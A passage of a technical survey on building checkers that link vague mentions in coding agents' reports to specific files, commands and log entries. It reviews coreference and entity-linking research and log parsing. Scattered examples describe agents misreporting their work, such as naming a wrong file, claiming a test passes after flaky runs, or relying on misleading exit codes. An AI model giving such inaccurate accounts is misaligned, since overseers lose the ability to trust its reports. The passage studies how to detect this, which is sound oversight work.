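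The same base model can be good or bad at long-range references, depending on how its developers train it and feed it the text. The weaker entry read these French texts through a scrolling window, but the organisers did not isolate the cause of its lower scores. They also warn that documents with long-range references contain many short-range ones, and that language and genre affect the scores.

### Resolving a reference and noticing that it is ambiguous

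The shared tasks assume that every mention has a correct cluster, so they can't measure whether a model notices an ambiguous reference. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tests resolving references and detecting ambiguity together. It uses AmbiCoref, a set of 1,930 English sentences that each mention two people and then use "he" or "she". In 962 sentences, the verb favours one person. For example, most readers take "he" to be Matthew in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". The other 968 are ambiguous, such as "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon".

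The main models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and each responded to every sentence three times. The simplest prompt contained only the sentence and a question such as "Who wanted to ask a question?" Five other prompts mentioned possible ambiguity in different words. Shore and colleagues also tried two of these prompts on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

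| Who answered | Prompt | Clear sentences resolved correctly | Ambiguous sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | five options, from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | may answer "Ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | reason step by step, then answer | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
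| GPT-4o | may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved" from the context? | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| o3 | may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |

Given only the question, both models resolved the clear sentences well but missed most of the ambiguous ones. Prompts that got them to notice ambiguity also made them call clear sentences ambiguous. No prompt produced high scores on both kinds of sentence, and o3's extra reasoning didn't help. The same wording could also affect models differently. For example, permission to answer "Ambiguous" greatly changed GPT-4o's results but hardly changed Llama's.

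A model that answered "Ambiguous" at random would lose at least as much accuracy on the clear sentences as it gained on the ambiguous ones, so its percentages of correct answers on the two kinds could add up to at most 100. GPT-4o's add up to 125 when it may answer "Ambiguous", and o3's to 115. The models can therefore tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but changing the prompt mostly changes how willing they are to answer "Ambiguous".

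The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because people could answer "probably Matthew", and Shore and colleagues counted that as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an ambiguous one. If only confident answers count, people got 50.9% of the clear sentences right. Shore and colleagues also acknowledge that the clear sentences only lean towards one reading, so a model that calls one "Ambiguous" when a prompt asks whether it has any doubt is too cautious but not plainly wrong.

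The trade-off could be a bad one for a checker. Suppose ten of 100 mentions are ambiguous (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the share in agents' reports). At GPT-4o's rates, a checker allowed to answer "Ambiguous" would catch about six more of the ten but lose correct links for about 41 of the other 90. Most claims that depend on those 41 links would be left undecided even though the references were clear.

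Shore and colleagues suspect training is responsible, because common training and evaluation methods give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward a confident guess. They expect models to improve quickly if developers fix that. They don't know how far the trade-off extends to other tasks. When they tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using 62 pairs of items, the models flagged at most 21% of the ambiguous items, which left little room for a trade-off to appear.

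### What the tests measure

Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, argues that people draw more conclusions from coreference test scores than the scores support. The tests define coreference differently and rank models differently. Language models do well on the standard tests, and better than earlier systems on some types of text and coreference, but they often fail when the test conditions change slightly in ways a person would be expected to handle.

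Scores in the shared tasks depend partly on how the data was annotated and converted. The Hindi annotators distinguished a thing from its parts, but the clusters often merge the two, so the 2025 competition treated them as the same. By that standard, a config folder and a file inside it could count as one entity, and a checker that confused them would lose no points. In the 2026 edition, the baseline scored only 6.8 on a new Latin dataset, mostly because the organisers' conversion program had left out some of the annotations. It reached about 37 after they found and fixed the error.

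Some researchers use narrower tests, in which a model has to use common sense to resolve a reference in a carefully built sentence. Novák and colleagues consider these tests too narrow, because coreference in real texts covers many more phenomena. AmbiCoref is narrow too, since each of its sentences is short and has only two plausible candidates for the reference. To find out how well a model resolves references in agents' reports, a developer would have to test it on such reports.

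### From novels to logs

References are in some ways harder to resolve in a long log than in a long novel. A character in a novel usually reappears every few pages, so a system can follow the chain of mentions. In a trajectory, an error message may appear once, thousands of lines before the report mentions "the earlier error", with no other mention in between. The 2026 organisers also ordered their documents by the longest gap between neighbouring mentions and saw much the same pattern, which is mildly reassuring. But their documents are literature and speech, where the gaps don't contain dozens of near-identical error messages.

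Repeated names usually help a coreference system, because the same name in one story nearly always means the same character. In the session with the two retry tests, such a system would correctly group the client test's path in e1 with the same path in e4. But the first run failed and the second passed, so a checker also needs to tell the two runs apart, and the grouping doesn't do that.

None of the datasets in the shared tasks mixes prose with file paths, code and program output. Language models may handle that mixture well, since they are trained on a lot of code, but these scores don't measure that.

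There appears to be no public benchmark for linking the phrases in an agent's report to its own trajectory. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) presents the closest benchmark, RepoRef. It has 400 excerpts from Gitter, a chat service for open-source developers, and each contains an indirect reference such as "I opened a ticket for this". The agent has to find the exact GitHub issue, pull request or commit the developer meant. It can search GitHub with 22 read-only tools.

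The developers originally posted a link to the item, which gave Fuchs and colleagues the right answer. A language model then replaced the link in the message with an indirect phrase. Nearly every agent was limited to ten tool calls.

| Agent | References resolved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 52.0% |
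| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% |

Two smaller and older models scored 4% or less. For 18.5% of the excerpts, no agent found the intended answer, but Fuchs and colleagues inspected 50 of these and found that the evidence supported that answer each time. Commits were the hardest to find, probably because they contain little text and an agent often has to read the code change to recognise one. References to "the fix" in agent reports may be hard to resolve for the same reason.

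In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the right item never appeared in the search results. When it did appear, these models picked it 87% to 91% of the time. On a subset of 280 references, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 23% with one tool call, 64% with six and 74% with sixteen.

A report checker already has the full trajectory, so a program can list every command and edited file without searching for them. The better comparison is therefore the 87% to 91%, which happens to be close to the 90% that the error model assumed for correct links. It is only a rough guide, because the references for which the agent found the right item may have been the easier ones, and because some trajectories contain many more similar candidates than a list of search results does.

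RepoRef can't show whether the models notice ambiguity, because Fuchs and colleagues removed the ambiguous references. They discarded an excerpt if the conversation contained too little evidence, or if a language model judged that another item fitted it at least as well. These filters reduced about 2,600 excerpts to 2,000. That reduction doesn't measure how often developers write ambiguously, because these developers had posted a link and didn't need to describe the item. But an agent that writes "that test" after a long session may be in a similar position, since the referent is obvious to it and nothing prompts it to add the missing detail.

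### A separate check for ambiguity

Models rarely point out that a mention is ambiguous while they resolve it, so a checker could first ask about ambiguity in a separate request, then resolve only the mentions judged unambiguous. The best evidence for this comes from a small study of pronouns, *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025) gave models sentences such as one in which an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere, where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form.

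Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Aya Expanse (8 billion) had to choose what "it" referred to in ambiguous sentences, from a list that included "any of the above objects". They almost never chose that option. When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both models answered yes for every one of these sentences, and they correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of a set of clear sentences. So the models could recognise the ambiguity but didn't use that ability when choosing a referent.

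This looks much better than the result for GPT-4o, but the test was easier. Each clear sentence contained only one object that "it" could mean, as when a chef prepares a dish and serves it, so a model could pass by counting the candidates. The sentences in AmbiCoref always name two people, so the model has to judge whether the context favours one of them, and there it flagged far too many as ambiguous. A checker would also have to judge context. If a session has two config files and the agent edited only one, a model that counts candidates would wrongly call "the config" ambiguous.

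The check therefore has to include the candidates and the evidence, such as the log of the agent's edits. Claimify also separates this check from the rewriting, but it uses only the question and the answer. Shore and colleagues mention that several rounds of prompts might hide the trade-off, but they didn't test that. A separate check may just move the mistakes to an earlier request, where the model wrongly flags clear mentions as ambiguous before the checker has tried to resolve them.

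The wording of the question also matters. When Dang and colleagues asked directly whether "it" could refer to the train, the models agreed about 60% of the time. One model agreed nearly as often when the engineer had detached the engine, leaving no train to send. A checker that asked "Could 'that test' mean this one?" about each candidate would probably get too many yeses. The models also preferred the first object in the sentence, and Shore and colleagues dropped their list of possible referents after they saw signs that its order caused bias. A checker that shows a model several candidates should shuffle them.

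### Sampling several answers

A checker could instead resolve the same mention several times and treat disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. Claimify uses a version of this, requiring a sentence to pass in two of three answers. With this method, the model doesn't have to judge its own uncertainty, but the little available evidence goes against the simplest form.

Shore and colleagues counted how often a model, given the same five options as the people, chose the same answer in all three runs. If ambiguity made a model's answers less consistent, all three should have matched much less often on the ambiguous sentences.

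| | Same answer on clear sentences | Same answer on ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People (different annotators) | 21.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% |

GPT-4o's agreement was only three points lower on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. A checker that treated any disagreement as ambiguity would flag about 60% of the ambiguous sentences and 57% of the clear ones, which is barely better than guessing. The measure is strict, since it counts "definitely Matthew" and "probably Matthew" as different answers. A checker needs only the candidate the model picked, and agreement on that may be more informative. Newer models may also behave differently. But a model that strongly favors, for example, the first candidate will repeat that choice however often the checker queries it.

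Changing the question between attempts may work better. Gan and colleagues trained models both to find what a later phrase refers to and to find which later phrases refer to an earlier one, then combined the answers. This improved accuracy, but they did not measure whether disagreement between the answers revealed ambiguity. Porada found that small changes disrupt models, so an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the reference.

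For a report, the natural thing to vary is the context. A checker could resolve "that test" once from the user's request and the report, and once from the log and the report. In the session, these would probably give different tests, while "the config" can be resolved only from the log. The method correctly distinguishes the two mentions in this one session, but nobody has tested it on real reports.

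## How is a mention linked to a file or a piece of code?

To check a claim about "the config", a checker needs a path that it can open. Entity linking can find that path, and software engineering researchers used versions of it on forum posts and e-mails long before agents wrote reports. It works for files and for parts of files, such as functions and classes. Commands and log entries need extra care because an agent can run the same command many times.

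### From words to a path

1. Find the mentions in the report, and separate them from ordinary words that happen to match a name in the code.
2. Build the inventory. It holds the files that the agent read, edited, created or deleted, the other files in the repository, and the functions and classes that a parser (a program that analyses source code) finds in them.
3. List the candidates for each mention.
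4. Score each candidate on how well it fits the mention.
5. Link the mention to the highest-scoring candidate if its score reaches a threshold and leads the next one by a set margin. If no candidate reaches the threshold, answer "none". If the leaders are too close, leave the link open and keep the list.

An incomplete inventory can leave out the right answer before scoring starts, as when Lei and Lei's search omitted the directory that held database.py. If an agent writes "I removed the old config", that file is missing from the file tree at the end of the session, so the checker has to find it in the record of the run. Git's list of tracked files leaves out files that developers have told Git to ignore, such as build output and local settings. Each inventory entry needs a timestamp because a file's contents can change during a session.

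If the agent gives a full path, the checker doesn't need to score anything. For vaguer mentions, five features help.

| Feature | Where it helps | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Match with all or part of the path | "server/test_retry.py" | "test_retry.py", when two folders hold that file |
| Kind of artifact | "the class" rules out functions and folders | "the test" can be a file or one function in it |
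| What the agent did to it | "I added" points to a file that the agent edited | the agent edited the wrong file |
| Recency | "that file", straight after an edit | the agent opened another file before it wrote the report |
| The user's request | the report repeats the user's words | the agent worked on something else |

### Scoring "the config"

The example session has two files in the config folder. Suppose that the repository also has a pyproject.toml, a settings file for Python projects, which the agent never opened. All three are configuration files, so all three are candidates, and the two test files drop out. Each feature gets a value between 0 and 1, and the score is a weighted sum:

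$$S = x_{\text{name}} + x_{\text{kind}} + 2\,x_{\text{action}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{recency}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{request}}$$

The weights and values here are invented for illustration. A name match counts as 0.5 because "config" matches only the folder, and recency is the number of the last event that touched the file, divided by five.

| Candidate | Name | Kind | Action | Recency | Request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
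| config/test.yaml | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.8 |
| config/prod.yaml | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| pyproject.toml | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 2.5 and a margin of 1, the checker links "the config" to config/test.yaml. The action feature determines this result, because the agent wrote "I added" and edited only that file. Without the feature, config/test.yaml drops to 1.8 and config/prod.yaml leads with 2.0. Neither reaches the threshold, so the checker returns "none". Lowering the threshold to 1.5 and removing the margin, still without the feature, would produce a wrong link to config/prod.yaml.

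The action feature has to reward any file the agent edited, not just the file that gained a timeout. Otherwise the checker would be choosing the candidate that makes the claim true. Even a general feature mixes evidence about what the agent meant with evidence about what it did. Suppose the user had asked for a timeout in the production config and the agent had edited config/test.yaml by mistake. The request would raise the score of config/prod.yaml to 3.5, still below 3.8, so the checker would leave the link open. But the claim should count as contradicted, because the request identifies one file and the agent didn't change it. A checker can avoid this error by using the request first, and the log of actions only when the request doesn't settle the link.

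A "none" result doesn't always leave the claim "undecided". If the agent had edited no configuration file at all, the claim would be false for every candidate, so the checker could still reject it.

### API names in forum posts and e-mails

An API is the set of functions and classes that a software library offers to programmers, and researchers also use the word for a single function or class. Programmers discuss APIs by shortened names, and researchers have tried to link these names to the official entries. The main work described here dates from 2010 to 2022, so its scores are out of date, but they show which steps of the procedure matter most.

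Early linkers relied on text matching. In 2010 Bacchelli and colleagues linked developers' e-mails to source code with Miler, a tool that used string matching and text search (Thung, Irsan and colleagues, 2023, *APIHARVEST*). In 2012 Dagenais and Robillard linked API names in documentation, mailing lists and forums. They listed the possible entries for each name and applied a series of filters to remove the wrong ones. According to *ARCLIN* (Huo and Zhang, 2022), the filters handled incomplete names but not API names that are also common words, because the patterns used to find names did not distinguish these from ordinary English.

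The common-word problem arises because programmers name functions after ordinary verbs and nouns. In "I managed to use view once", "view" is a PyTorch function, but in "to view the internal data" it is an ordinary verb. Huo and Zhang cite earlier work that found that 35.1% of the uses of "apply" in forum posts about the Pandas library referred to a function. Agents' reports have the same problem with words such as "main", "build", "setup" and "index". For example, "the main change" rarely refers to main.py.

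ARCLIN is the linker that Huo and Zhang built. Its recogniser, a small neural network, first decides from the sentence whether a word is an API mention at all. It learned from names that were easy to spot, such as those with a dot or brackets, which a program then shortened in the training text so that the network had to rely on context. Another model predicts which library the sentence is about. ARCLIN then scores each candidate on similarity of wording and on the parts of the name that the mention and the entry share. For a mention with parts *M* and an entry with parts *E*, the shared-parts score is

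$$\text{Sim}_J = \frac{\sum_{w \in M \cap E} \text{IDF}(w)}{\sum_{w \in E} \text{IDF}(w)}$$

Inverse document frequency (IDF) is high for parts that occur in few entries, so "reshape" gets a high weight and "numpy", which occurs in every NumPy entry, gets a low one. ARCLIN returns "none" if the two similarities add up to less than 1.1.

The test set, Py-mention, has 558 mentions in 2,830 sentences from Stack Overflow. The inventory has 23,857 entries from five Python libraries.

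| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the full official name | 1.00 | 0.070 | 0.131 |
| The same, after expanding three common abbreviations | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.478 |
| APIReal, a linker from 2018 | 0.787 | 0.604 | 0.683 |
| ARCLIN | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| ARCLIN without the recogniser | 0.112 | 0.783 | 0.195 |
| ARCLIN without the library predictor | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.680 |

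The comparison with APIReal is somewhat unfair because APIReal relies on formatting that the test removed and covers only three of the five libraries. The other rows are more useful. People wrote the full official name only 7% of the time, so a linker that requires it makes no wrong links but misses almost all mentions. Without the recogniser, ARCLIN tries to link every word, and about nine in ten of its links are wrong. For instance, it links the word "where" to numpy.where().

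The test also overstates how well linkers perform, because the annotators discarded any sentence whose referent they were unsure of. ARCLIN did much worse on libraries it had not trained on. It scored 0.798 on NumPy after training on all five libraries but 0.574 after training on Pandas alone. A private repository would always be an unfamiliar library for a linker of this type.

Some of ARCLIN's rules don't suit files. It considers an entry only if the first two letters of the entry's last part match those of the mention. If "the config" refers to config/test.yaml, this rule would exclude the right file before any scoring, because the last part of its path is test.yaml. The shared-parts score for "test_retry.py" would be nearly the same for the client's copy and the server's copy, because their paths differ only in a word that the agent left out.

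Linking the name of a whole API is closer to resolving "the config" than linking the name of a single function. *Resolving API Mentions in Informal Documents* (Uddin and Robillard, 2017) describes a linker for words such as "Jackson", which may mean one of several Java libraries or a person. A classifier gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1, using the name, the surrounding text, nearby code and the library's popularity. If no candidate scores above 0.5, the linker marks the mention as false. If one does, the linker chooses it. If several do, the linker applies filters based on relationships between libraries rather than taking the highest score, because similar libraries have similar descriptions. For example, in the sentence "In apache-camel, Jackson can deserialize JSON", a filter picks Apache Camel, which has a module for working with Jackson, over the better-known Jackson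 library.

A checker could use relationships between files in the same way. If the sentence before "the config" is about the server, a configuration file that the server loads is a better candidate than one it doesn't. Uddin and Robillard published no scores for their method and left its evaluation to future work. They listed nine sources of ambiguity and handled six. One of the three they left out arises when an API has versions for different platforms and people use one name for all of them. Test and production settings can be ambiguous in a similar way.

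### Finding the entity and judging what the text says about it

In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) checked descriptions of code by tracing each named thing back to the code. Seven language models wrote 411 summaries of Java methods, which yielded 9,933 samples, each pairing a named thing, such as a variable or a class, with the sentences that mention it. Human annotators found at least one wrong description in 130 of the summaries (31.6%), although only 303 of the samples (3.1%) were wrong.

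ETF splits the work between ordinary programs and a language model:

- A parser lists the entities in the code.
- A language model lists the entities in the summary, and a program removes any that the model made up.
- String matching compares the two lists. If a name in the summary has no match in the code, ETF treats its sentences as unsupported.
- For each match, the language model reads the code and the sentences about that entity, and judges whether they are correct.

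Maharaj and colleagues also tried having a language model collect the sentences about each entity, but it altered some, missed some and invented others. Simple string rules did better and cost less. The program that removes made-up entities also matters, because 36% of the entities listed by a small model, CodeLlama-7B, were not in the summary, compared with 0.15% for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. A report checker can apply the same test with little computation by confirming that every mention it extracts appears word for word in the report.

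The table gives F1 scores averaged over the right and wrong classes. In the direct condition, the model read the code and the summary and listed the errors in one request.

| Model | Whole summary, direct | Whole summary, with ETF | Single entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

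Tracing entities helped every model here, though the direct scores are so low that almost any structure might have helped. GPT-4o was better at finding entities than at judging what the summary said about them. Its list of entities overlapped with the human list by 0.81 (the number in both lists divided by the number in either), and it labelled their types with an F1 of 0.92, but it scored only 0.61 on judging the descriptions. For example, a method called getJobID only returns -1, yet a model described how it looked up a job in a database. The summary refers to the right method but describes it wrongly, so a checker that stopped once it found the method would accept the claim.

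ETF counts a summary as wrong if any entity in it is wrong, so small errors add up, as they do across the claims in a report. With about 24 samples per summary, a judge that wrongly rejected 3% of correct samples would reject about half of the correct summaries if its errors were independent.

Some errors came from the matching step. One summary used "prepared statement" for the class PreparedStatement, and ETF could miss the mention because of the changed form. Another restated the code at greater length, and ETF treated the added names as unsupported even though the restatement was accurate. Models also confused a method with a same-named method that it called. Duplicate names can therefore cause errors even within one short method, and a repository has far more of them.

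### Searching for the code that a text describes

Software engineers use the term traceability for links between documents and the code they describe. Older methods treat a paragraph as a search query and rank the source files by similarity to it. Issue localisation applies the same idea to bug reports, using the description of a fault to find the files that need to change. Test data is plentiful because researchers can take the answer from the change that eventually fixed the fault.

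These methods can supply candidates for a report checker, but they have a different goal. A bug report may attribute the bug to the wrong file, and a good localiser should find the right one anyway. A checker that did this with an agent's report would miss the misattributions it is supposed to catch. Localisers also typically return a ranked list that users can look through, while a checker has to choose one file or none.

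Fuchs and colleagues tested how well agents find issues, pull requests and commits, while *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) provides evidence on folders. It studies context files, which are instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md that coding agents load at the start of a session. Some of these files contain dependency rules such as "the GUI must not import cmk/base", and checking such a rule with a program requires identifying the folder that "the GUI" refers to. Claude Opus 5.5 read each rule with the project's list of folders and listed the folders that the rule covers. It could also mark a rule as uncheckable when the mapping was unclear. The study could check 176 of the 357 rules, and these 176 became 184 after splitting and removing duplicates.

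An ordinary program then looked for code that broke the rules and flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day someone wrote them. Human review confirmed only 33, so roughly a third of the reported violations were false. In 15 of the others, the model's version of the rule did not match the sentence or left out an exception, and in two more the program had resolved an import to the wrong place. Among 80 rules that had passed, reviewers found only two whose structured version did not fully express the sentence. Not all of these were linking errors, but the pattern fits the error model for wrong links. A wrong mapping tends to create a conflict between the text and the code, so mapping errors are concentrated among the contradicted claims. A designer who can review only some of a checker's links should start with the ones behind "contradicted".

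### How many files can "the config" mean?

The kind of artifact is a feature that can take a lot of work to compute from file names, even for one type of configuration. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) collected the files that configure coding agents in public repositories, and needed 358 path patterns to cover six tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The patterns fall under ten mechanisms, among them instruction files, skills, hooks and settings. Most patterns depend on details of what each tool loads. Cursor, for example, reads .mdc files in .cursor/rules but ignores a README.md there. Some paths, such as .claude/memory, look like configuration but the tools don't read them.

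Of 40,901 repositories in the sample, 10,944 had at least one such file, and 4,124 of these used two or more mechanisms. In one of those 4,124, an agent's statement "I updated the config" could refer to a settings file, an instruction file or a hook. It could also refer to the application's own settings, such as config/test.yaml, which the patterns don't include because they cover only the tools that write code. The patterns also change over time, and Baltes and colleagues check 438 pages of vendor documentation for changes every week.

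A checker could still use the catalogue as its list for the kind feature. In 100 repositories with known configuration, the patterns found 383 of the 386 configuration files and folders that reviewers identified. The reviewers were agents running Claude Opus 5.5, and Baltes and colleagues warn that the reviewers' labels are not independent, because a Claude tool had also helped to develop the patterns. A good list improves the choice of candidates but adds little to the ranking, since every file on it fits the word "config" equally well. To rank the candidates, the checker still has to rely on what the agent did and what the user asked for.

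### Names of files that do not exist

A checker may also find a precise name that matches nothing in the code. Treude and Baltes (2026, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*) looked for such names in the instruction files of 356 repositories. They used DOCER, a tool built for ordinary documentation, which extracts anything that looks like a code name and checks whether it still occurs in the code. In 82 repositories (23.0%), at least one name that was in the code when the instruction file first appeared was no longer there.

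The 23.0% figure sounds worse than it is, because only 230 of the 18,048 names that DOCER tracked (1.27%) had vanished. One of the researchers inspected 50 of these and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. The false alarms came from common English words and generic terms that had once occurred in the code, so the common-word problem affects missing names too. Treude and Baltes call the 23.0% a sign that such a check is feasible rather than an exact rate.

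A report checker couldn't use DOCER unchanged. The tool ignores any name that occurs in neither the old nor the new version of the code, treating it as noise, so it would miss a file that an agent invented.

Ghimire and Damian counted differently, including names that had never existed. They extracted 41,090 paths from context files and searched the repository for each one, also accepting paths that matched the end of a longer path. They could not find 5.3% of the paths, and reviewed 180 of the missing ones by hand.

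| Why the path had no match | Paths |
|---|---|
| The text gave a wrong path for this repository | 76 |
| The text was not about a path in this repository | 53 |
| It was a placeholder or an example | 20 |
| The extraction program misread the text | 18 |
| The file was generated, or Git ignored it | 13 |

Only 42% of the missing paths were real errors, so the estimated error rate is 2.2%. A program that treated every missing path as a false claim would be wrong more often than right. More than half of the estimated real errors had been wrong from the start, including references to planned folders that nobody created and to files that seemed invented. The rest had become outdated when the code changed.

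The closest evidence here for how people and agents write about files comes from context files rather than reports. About a quarter of these files were first committed with visible traces of an agent, and they had about the same share of missing paths as the others (4.9% against 5.5%). An agent writes its report just after the work, so fewer of the paths should be out of date, but it can still invent or mistype one.

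Accepting partial paths worked well in this study, with 99 of 100 reviewed matches correct, but that result covers only whether a described file or folder exists. A checker also has to know which file the agent meant. If a repository could contain two copies of "test_retry.py", a search for that name succeeds when either one exists. The checker should therefore accept a partial path only if exactly one entry fits.

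In 27 of the 76 real errors, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed src/auth/login.py, but the only file of that name is src/accounts/login.py. Linking the claim to the existing file would hide the agent's error, so the checker should keep the path the agent wrote and record the other file as a possible explanation. If the log shows an edit to that file, a developer can see that the agent did the work but reported the wrong path.

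If a report gives a full path and no such file has ever existed, "contradicted" is usually the right verdict, but the checker has to rule out other explanations first. It should search the files on disk as well as those Git tracks, include files that existed earlier in the session, and ignore capitalization when comparing names. Ghimire and Damian found a context file that referred to SKILL.md as skill.md. The checker should also confirm that the sentence is about this repository, since an agent may mention a path on a server or give an example.

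Outdated instructions can also put paths that no longer exist into a report. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studies agents in three real cases where an instruction file still named a path that had since moved. The old path appeared once in a command to run, once as a place to go and once in a procedure to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that an instruction file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex CLI told agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

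They also ran an experiment on 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code disagreed about a convention, such as whether to print or log messages or how to store amounts of money. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated instruction file in 90.1% of their choices. The experiment tested only coding conventions, so it doesn't show how often an agent would repeat a path to a missing file in its report. But a designer might well treat the instruction file as part of the user's request, and the scoring would then favour a path that the file names. If an agent in the Codex repository had reported "I updated the document", a checker that scored this way would match "the document" to the path in the instructions and find no file there. A file should therefore earn points for appearing in the instructions only if it existed when the agent did the work.

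## How is a mention linked to a command or a log entry?

A checker can look up a file by its path, but a command run has no name of its own. Agents describe runs by what happened in them ("the test run", "the rerun", "the failed build"), and one description can fit many runs, since an agent fixing a bug may run the same test ten times. The phrase "the test run" refers to one run in "the test run took forty seconds", probably to the last run in "the test run is clean", and to several or all of the runs in "the test run kept timing out".

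Log entries are even harder to link, because an entry is often one line among thousands and may have no label except a time. The procedure for linking files still applies, but the checker has to build its own inventory of events from the trajectory and decide when two events are the same.

### When are two runs the same event?

Event coreference is the task of finding which expressions refer to the same event. In a news story, "the earthquake" and "the disaster" may describe one event, and a reader can usually tell because the place, time and people involved match. By that standard, every run in a trajectory is a separate event because each has its own time. This is right for "the build failed twice", which requires two failed builds, but too strict for "the test passes". If the agent ran the test twice and changed nothing in between, either run is evidence, and the checker doesn't need to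 know which one the agent meant.

So whether two runs count as the same event depends on the claim.

| Claim | Example | Which runs can stand in for each other |
|---|---|---|
| about the present state | "The test passes now" | runs of the same test, with no change between them that could affect the result |
| about an action | "I reran the suite" | any run that fits the description |
| about history | "It failed twice" | none, because each run counts |
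| about one run | "The run took forty seconds" | none, because only that run took that long |

In the session with the two retry tests, e1 and e4 run the same command, but the agent edited config/test.yaml between them, in e3, so only e4 counts as evidence for "passes now".

A program also needs a way to tell when two commands are the same. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that keep trying after something outside their control has blocked the task. It counts a later tool call as an exact repeat if the tool and its recorded arguments are identical. That works for measuring persistence, but a program that links mentions to commands would need to ignore some differences, such as an added option that prints more detail without changing which tests run. It would also need to compare the folders where the commands ran, because the same command can run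 different tests in different folders.

Repeated runs of the same command sometimes give different results, even when nothing else has changed. One of the faults that Chen and colleagues inject makes a Git command fail once and then succeed when the agent retries it. Tests can be unreliable too. Suppose an agent runs a test five times without changing anything, and it passes only on the last run. A checker that links "the test passes now" to the latest run will return "supported". If it groups the five runs, it will find that only one passed, which a developer would want to know before merging the code.

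### Making a trajectory linkable

Most of the work is bookkeeping that an ordinary program can do before any model reads the report.

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| a number for each tool call | words of order, such as "earlier" |
| the parsed command | finding the program and its arguments in a long line of shell code |
| the working directory | "pytest test_retry.py" runs the client test in one folder and the server test in another |
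| the exit code of each command | telling success from failure |
| test identifiers and results | showing which tests ran, failed or were skipped |
| the output, split into entries | linking a mention to one error instead of a whole screen of text |
| the files changed so far | showing whether a result is older than the last edit |

Each tool call should have its own number, because an agent can make several calls in one step. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) records the step and the call's position within it, since one call may finish the work and the next may test it.

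An exit code may also belong to a different command from the one a report mentions. In a trajectory that Luo, Wei and colleagues print, an agent compiles a mathematical proof and then lists the resulting files in the same tool call. A shell normally returns the exit code of the last command, so a checker that stores one code per call would record whether the listing worked, not whether the proof compiled. (The agent later had the shell print the compiler's own code.) Similarly, when an agent passes test output through a filter, the code usually comes from the filter. The statement "no tests failed" can also mislead, because it is true of a run that found no tests. Pytest, a common program for running Python tests, returns a special code in that case.

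Some logs also record a single event many times. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, evaluated agents from recorded traces, many of which were too long for a language model to read. They removed messages from the steps that the conversation history had duplicated. An index that kept the copies would list one error several times, and a checker could mistake it for a recurring error.

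### Turning a log line into an entry

Log parsing splits each line into a template, which is the fixed text that a programmer wrote, and variables, which the program filled in when it ran. Suppose that the server test in e2 had printed this line:

`10:15:22 ERROR retry: request 4821 failed after 3 attempts: ConnectionRefusedError`

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Template | `{time} ERROR retry: request {id} failed after {count} attempts: {error}` |
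| Variables | 10:15:22; 4821; 3; ConnectionRefusedError |

The template matters most for checking claims that something is gone. If the agent reruns the test and the same fault occurs, the new log line will have a different time and request number. A checker that searches the new output for the exact old line will find no match and wrongly support the claim "the earlier error is gone". A search for the template will find the new line.

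But a checker can't ignore all the variables. In the table above, the parser treated the name of the error as a variable, so a KeyError reported through the same line would have the same template as the refused connection, and a checker that compared only templates would treat the two errors in the session as one. The name of the missing setting matters too. If the agent adds "timeout" and the next run fails with KeyError 'retries', the earlier error is gone, but "the KeyError is gone" is false. For error lines, a safe design compares the template, the type of error and any name in quotation marks, and ignores times and request numbers.

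Developers built many log parsers for server logs, which repeat the same kinds of line. A parser that learns templates from repetition has few examples to use when a line appears only once in a trajectory. A good score on server logs is therefore weak evidence that a parser will work on an agent's tool output, which mixes compiler errors, test results, file listings and source code. A checker can avoid part of the problem by having the test program write its results to a structured file, which pytest and many similar tools can do.

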